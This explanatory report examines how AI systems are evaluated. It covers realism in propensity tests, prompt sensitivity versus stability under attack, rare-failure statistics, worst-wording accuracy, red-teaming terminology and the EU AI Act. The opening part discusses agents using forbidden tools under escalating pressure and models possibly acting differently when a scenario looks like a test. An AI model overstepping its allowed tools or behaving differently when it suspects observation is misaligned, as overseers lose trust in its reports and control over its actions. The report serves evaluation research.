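Evaluators respond to doubts about realism partly by making their scenarios more natural. Tang and colleagues don't mention an evaluation in the model's instructions, and their simulated user writes casually. Experts reviewed the PropensityBench scenarios. But few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, making a new argument each time. As with missing sensors, to estimate the rate in everyday use, evaluators need to weight each turn's result by how many users persist that long.

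Laban and colleagues accept that their simulated conversations don't represent real ones and present them as a way to study models rather than users. They argue that losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated user stays on topic and always supplies everything the model needs. On 31 tasks, the two models they tested became much less reliable even when the instructions came in just two pieces, which addresses the complaint that giving one detail per turn is unnatural.

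Another reply is that the difference between runs with and without pressure matters more than the absolute rate, because the same scenario's artificial features are present in both. This works only if the pressure doesn't make the scenario more artificial, and a series of ever more senior managers demanding the same result might well look like a test.

The scenarios may also make compliance look reasonable. An employee whose approved tool keeps failing, and whose director demands a result, might infer that the director has authorised the alternative. Sehwag and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with the explicit ban. A further control could include a real exemption from someone entitled to give one, to test whether the agent can tell a legitimate reason from insistence. A valid correction serves the same purpose in a conversation.

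One PropensityBench result shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when forbidden tools had alarming names, such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", and 59.3% when they had harmless names, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode", although the warnings and functions were identical. Sehwag and colleagues infer that the model's caution depends on obvious danger words. But an alarming name might also reveal that the scenario is a test, in which case 59.3% would be the more realistic figure. To find out, an evaluator could ask models in separate conversations whether each version looks like a test, then check whether those that do are the ones where agents avoid the tool.

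## How does prompt sensitivity differ from stability under attack?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a system's outputs change across the wordings ordinary users might send, while adversarial stability concerns the worst result an attacker can produce by searching for inputs that make the system fail. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, partly because an attacker can find failures that are too rare for most users to encounter.

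Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails when it receives the prompt x. The two kinds of test use f differently:

```
ordinary failure rate = average of f(x) over the wordings users send,
                        weighted by how often they send each one
result under attack   = highest f(x) among the prompts that an opponent
                        finds within stated limits
```

Metrics such as the standard deviation (SD) and PromptSensiScore (PSS) measure how much results vary between ordinary wordings, so they need a sample of prompts that resembles real use. An attack test doesn't need a representative sample, but it must specify what the opponent knows about the system, what they can see (only the replies, or also probabilities and the model's internal calculations) and how many attempts they get. Without these limits, a report that a system resisted attack means little, since almost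 any system can resist an opponent who gets one try.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines adversarial risk as the largest loss that any permitted change to an input can cause, averaged over all inputs. Tests can rarely measure this exactly because there are too many permitted changes to try. The worst result a search finds is therefore a lower limit on the largest possible loss, and a longer search can raise this limit but not lower it.

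| | Prompt sensitivity | Adversarial stability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Estimate how much wording matters to ordinary users | Find out whether an opponent can cause a failure |
| Inputs | A sample of wordings that users might send | Anything the opponent tries within the limits |
| Use of the system's replies | None until the test is over | Often guides the next attempt |
| Metrics | Average accuracy, SD, PSS | Worst result found, share of items that fail within N attempts, attempts before the first failure |
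| Valid conclusion | "With wordings like these, two users get different results 5% of the time" | "This opponent made 30% of items fail within 100 attempts" |
| Invalid conclusion | "No wording makes the system fail" | "Users will see failures on 30% of items" |

### One failure in a thousand

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 wordings of a cancellation request makes a customer-service system cancel the wrong account. If users choose their wordings at random from this set, the system succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance that someone who tries n random, independent wordings finds at least one failure is

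```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^n
```

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

An evaluator who tests 100 random wordings will therefore find no failures about 90% of the time and may report a perfect score. Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that handles a million of these requests would cancel about 1,000 wrong accounts, even if nobody attacked it.

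Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a more general version of the formula, in which each prompt has its own failure probability p:

```
aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × ... × (1 − p_n)
```

They also define the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among the n prompts, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose p is above a chosen threshold. These two measures can distinguish systems that have the same average:

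| | Every wording fails 0.1% of the time | One wording in 1,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 random tries | 63% | 63% |
| Highest failure probability of any wording | 0.1% | 100% |
| Share of wordings that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.1% |
| What an opponent can do | Keep sending any wording | Find the bad wording once and reuse it |

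An evaluator who sends each wording only once can't tell these systems apart.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probabilities in a set of prompts tend to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Their method takes the ten highest probabilities from a small test, transforms them with logarithms, fits a line to them, and extends that line to larger numbers of prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts fails 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 fails 1% of the time, the method predicts about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

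In tests on four Anthropic models, the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can predict what many more tries of the same kind would find, but not what an attacker would find by reading the replies and adapting.

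### What feedback adds

A guided search may need far fewer tries than a random one. Suppose an opponent can change ten features of a prompt, each with two settings, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations makes the system fail. An opponent who sees only success or failure gets no hint about which untried combination to try next, and will need about 512 tries on average even without repeating any.

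Suppose the opponent can also see the system's confidence, which falls slightly whenever one of the ten features has the setting the failure requires. The opponent can then find the failure in at most 11 tries by changing one feature at a time, keeping each change that lowers the confidence and undoing the others. Real systems are rarely this easy to attack, but the example shows why evaluators have to report what the opponent could see.

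Researchers noticed the same contrast earlier in image classifiers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes neural networks that seem robust to random noise but fail after small changes designed to fool them. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) places a middle case between these, in which the opponent can pick the most damaging change but only within a randomly chosen set of m directions. The geometry is simple for a classifier that takes d numbers as input and has a flat boundary between two classes. If r is the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary, then

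```
unrestricted opponent              r
opponent limited to m directions   roughly r × √(d/m)
random change                      roughly r × √d
```

With 10,000 input numbers, a random change has to be roughly 100 times as large as a targeted one to have the same effect. An opponent who controls 100 directions needs a change roughly 10 times as large as the targeted one. These figures don't apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. But an opponent can still concentrate on the few features that matter, while random variation is usually spread over many that hardly do.

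In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared random replacements of small pieces of text with replacements chosen by a search that had access to the model's internals. Both methods changed the same positions, so only the choice of replacement differed. They tested six small, older models: four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5.

Replacements chosen by search had a larger effect than random ones in every comparison. When Chan and colleagues changed up to 5% of the input to the smallest GPT-2 model, its output differed from the original by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 with searched replacements and by 0.18 with random ones. When they changed up to 30%, the figures were 0.64 and 0.57. The searched replacements also raised the models' prediction error more, which is less surprising because the search chose them for that purpose.

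The result depended on the size of the search. In GPT-2 with up to 30% of the text changed, considering 100 candidates at each position instead of one raised the average error from 8.91 to 11.65, though each additional candidate added less. None of this measures prompt sensitivity, because neither kind of replacement had to preserve the meaning. It does show that a test with random changes can underestimate what a search would find, even when both change the same amount of text. (Adaptive stress testing also searches, but only among faults that could occur in normal use.)

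### The worst wording

Worst-prompt accuracy lies between prompt sensitivity and stability under attack. The evaluator writes ordinary variants of a prompt, as in a rewording test, but reports only the accuracy on the worst variant, as in an attack.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a varied set of user requests. People then reviewed and revised the paraphrases, so each request had 11 wordings, including the original. The study scored models by win rate rather than accuracy. The win rate is the estimated probability that an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, so 50% means the two are equally good.

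Cao and colleagues calculated that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.86% with the best wordings and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. It scored 32.23% with the original wordings. The model is now old, but their method is still worth understanding.

They found the worst wording separately for each item and then averaged these scores. An alternative is to find the one prompt that does worst over the whole test:

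```
whole-test worst = lowest, over prompts j, of the average of Y(i,j) over items
per-item worst   = average, over items i, of the lowest Y(i,j) over prompts
```

In the four-item example from the section on metrics, each of the three prompts scored 75%, so the whole-test worst is 75%. But each prompt failed a different item, so only one of the four items passed with all three prompts, and the per-item worst is 25%. The per-item figure can never be higher than the whole-test one.

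The 9.38% is therefore what a user would get if every request happened to be in the worst of its 11 wordings, not the score of any particular style of prompt. The 54.86% is equally hard to reach, because the user would have to know the best wording for each request in advance.

The gap between the two definitions can be large because a wording that suits one item often doesn't suit another. Sadrieh found that this interaction between templates and items accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual items. Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging change for each benchmark as a whole, so the 0.38-point loss they found for Claude Opus 4.5 under paraphrase can't be compared with the 45-point gap for Llama-2.

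The worst score also depends on the number of wordings. Cao and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-70B-chat with every possible subset of the 11:

| Wordings per item | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 16.3 points |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 33.6 points |
| 10 | 9.9% | 54.1% | 44.2 points |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 points |

The paper considers ten paraphrases sufficient because the scores were levelling off. But the worst score was still falling by about half a point with each new wording, so 9.38% is not a true lower bound, and an attacker could try a hundred wordings instead of ten.

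Some of the gap may be chance. The standard deviation of the scores within an item averaged 15.6 points. If 11 scores are drawn from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the highest and lowest are about 50 points apart on average. Neither figure separates the effect of wording from run-to-run variation in the model or judge.

Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wordings would do badly. Different models seldom had the same worst wording. Even within the Llama family, all the models shared it for only 2% of items. When Llama-2-70B-chat was shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would get a better answer, it chose correctly 58.9% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. An attacker who can't query the model would probably struggle to identify its worst ordinary wording, but one with enough queries could try them all.

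One remedy averaged the model's probabilities over all 11 wordings at each step of writing an answer. This raised Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score from 9.38% to 31.36% and lowered its best score to the same figure. The two scores had to match because every wording of a request now led to the same calculation. A deployed system would receive only one wording and have to generate the others, so two users making the same request could still end up with different sets of wordings. An attacker could also send a prompt unlike any of the 11, so the improvement is little evidence of stability under attack.

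### Why neither property guarantees the other

A system can have low prompt sensitivity and still be unstable under attack. In the system with one bad wording in 1,000, two random wordings give different results only about 0.2% of the time, so its PSS is 0.002, far below the 0.1 that Zhuo and colleagues treat as highly robust. But an attacker who finds the bad wording can make the system fail every time.

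A system can also be very sensitive to its prompt but stable under a particular attack. Suppose a customer-service agent handles between 60% and 90% of ordinary refund requests correctly, depending on the wording. Suppose also that the payment software rejects any refund above £50 unless an employee approves it, and that the agent cannot bypass this check. No wording will then get an attacker an unauthorised refund of £500. The system is stable against this attack, though it still mishandles many ordinary customers' requests.

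This second case is possible because attack tests often count a different kind of failure, such as a broken rule rather than a wrong answer. They also allow only a limited number of attempts, so a system can pass an attack test and still fail on a wording that the opponent never tried. If both tests counted the same failures and the opponent could use every ordinary wording, a system that no opponent could break would also succeed with every ordinary wording. Likewise, when ordinary rewording often makes a system fail, an opponent can easily cause the same failures.

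Finding out how closely the two properties go together requires measuring both on the same models. Chan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. When they changed up to 5% of the text, the six models ranked in the same order by prediction error under random replacements and replacements found by a search. When they changed up to 30%, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.37. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the errors also reflect how well each model predicted the text before any changes. Random replacements also differ from ordinary rewording. Still, a good rank under heavy random damage didn't guarantee a good rank under a search.

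A better study would measure prompt sensitivity and stability under attack on the same items, with the same definition of failure. It could estimate prompt sensitivity from real users' wordings, then give an attacker 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts at each item and report how many items failed at each limit.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* notes that training classifiers on worst-case changes to their inputs makes them better at resisting attacks but worse on ordinary inputs. Developers therefore have to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for the extra protection.

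### Conflicting terms

Researchers don't use "adversarial", "robustness" and "stress test" consistently, so it is safer to look at how they chose their inputs than at which of these terms they used.

The best-known example is PromptBench, introduced in *PromptRobust* (2023). Zhu, Wang and colleagues altered prompts with typos, synonyms, added sentences and differently phrased instructions, and called all the resulting prompts adversarial. They admit to "a slight abuse of terminology", since ordinary users make many of these changes. Their stated purpose was to simulate such users rather than to attack.

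The typos and synonyms came from adapted versions of existing attack methods, which search for changes that make the model fail. Creating one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. A typo chosen this way isn't typical of the typos users make, even if it looks the same. The results therefore show how much damage user-like changes can do when they are selected to cause failure, not how much they usually do.

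Zhu and colleagues report in their introduction that changes to words lowered performance by an average of 39% relative to the original, though their table gives 31% and 33% for the two word-level methods. They also started with the three best of every ten prompts, so part of any loss may come from moving away from an unusually good prompt, which could happen with a random rewording too.

Comparing models shows why the attacker's access to them matters. GPT-4's average drop was 8%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT. However, searching for prompts that break GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT. GPT-4's drop may have been smaller because the model was more stable or because the attack was weaker.

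They also count Naik and colleagues' "and true is true" among their attacks, although it began as a fixed phrase in a stress test. The 2025 survey *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* separates natural variation from adversarial attacks but discusses PromptBench under natural variation. The same benchmark can therefore appear in either category.

NIST uses "stress test" for something closer to an attack. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes the three levels at which NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) evaluates applications. Model testing confirms an application's claimed capabilities. In red teaming, people "stress test and attempt to induce risks", and field testing examines the application's effects under regular use. In its *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, NIST tells red teamers to interact adversarially with the application and try to make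 it break its rules.

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used all three levels, so the programme keeps opponents separate from ordinary users, though it uses "stress test" to mean something other than Golsefid's graded damage to mathematics problems.

Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, limit their study of agents to "natural variation and incidental faults" and exclude adversarial attacks. An agent with a perfect robustness score in their study could still be easy to exploit. They also leave safety violations out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. An average can hide such failures even when nobody is attacking the system.

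### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats errors and attacks separately. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err.

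Suppose a loan applicant misspells an employer's name and a credit system misjudges the application as a result. This seems to fall under paragraph 4. If someone breaks into the application process and tries hundreds of misspellings until one produces an approval, paragraph 5 seems to fit better, even if the final text is identical. Paragraph 5 applies less clearly to a legitimate applicant who tries the same misspellings, since the applicant may not count as an unauthorised third party.

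The article doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of attempts a system must withstand. A provider could use a test with ordinary rewordings as evidence of compliance with paragraph 4, but it would be weak evidence for paragraph 5, which calls for a test with a realistic attacker.

Providers don't yet have to meet these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
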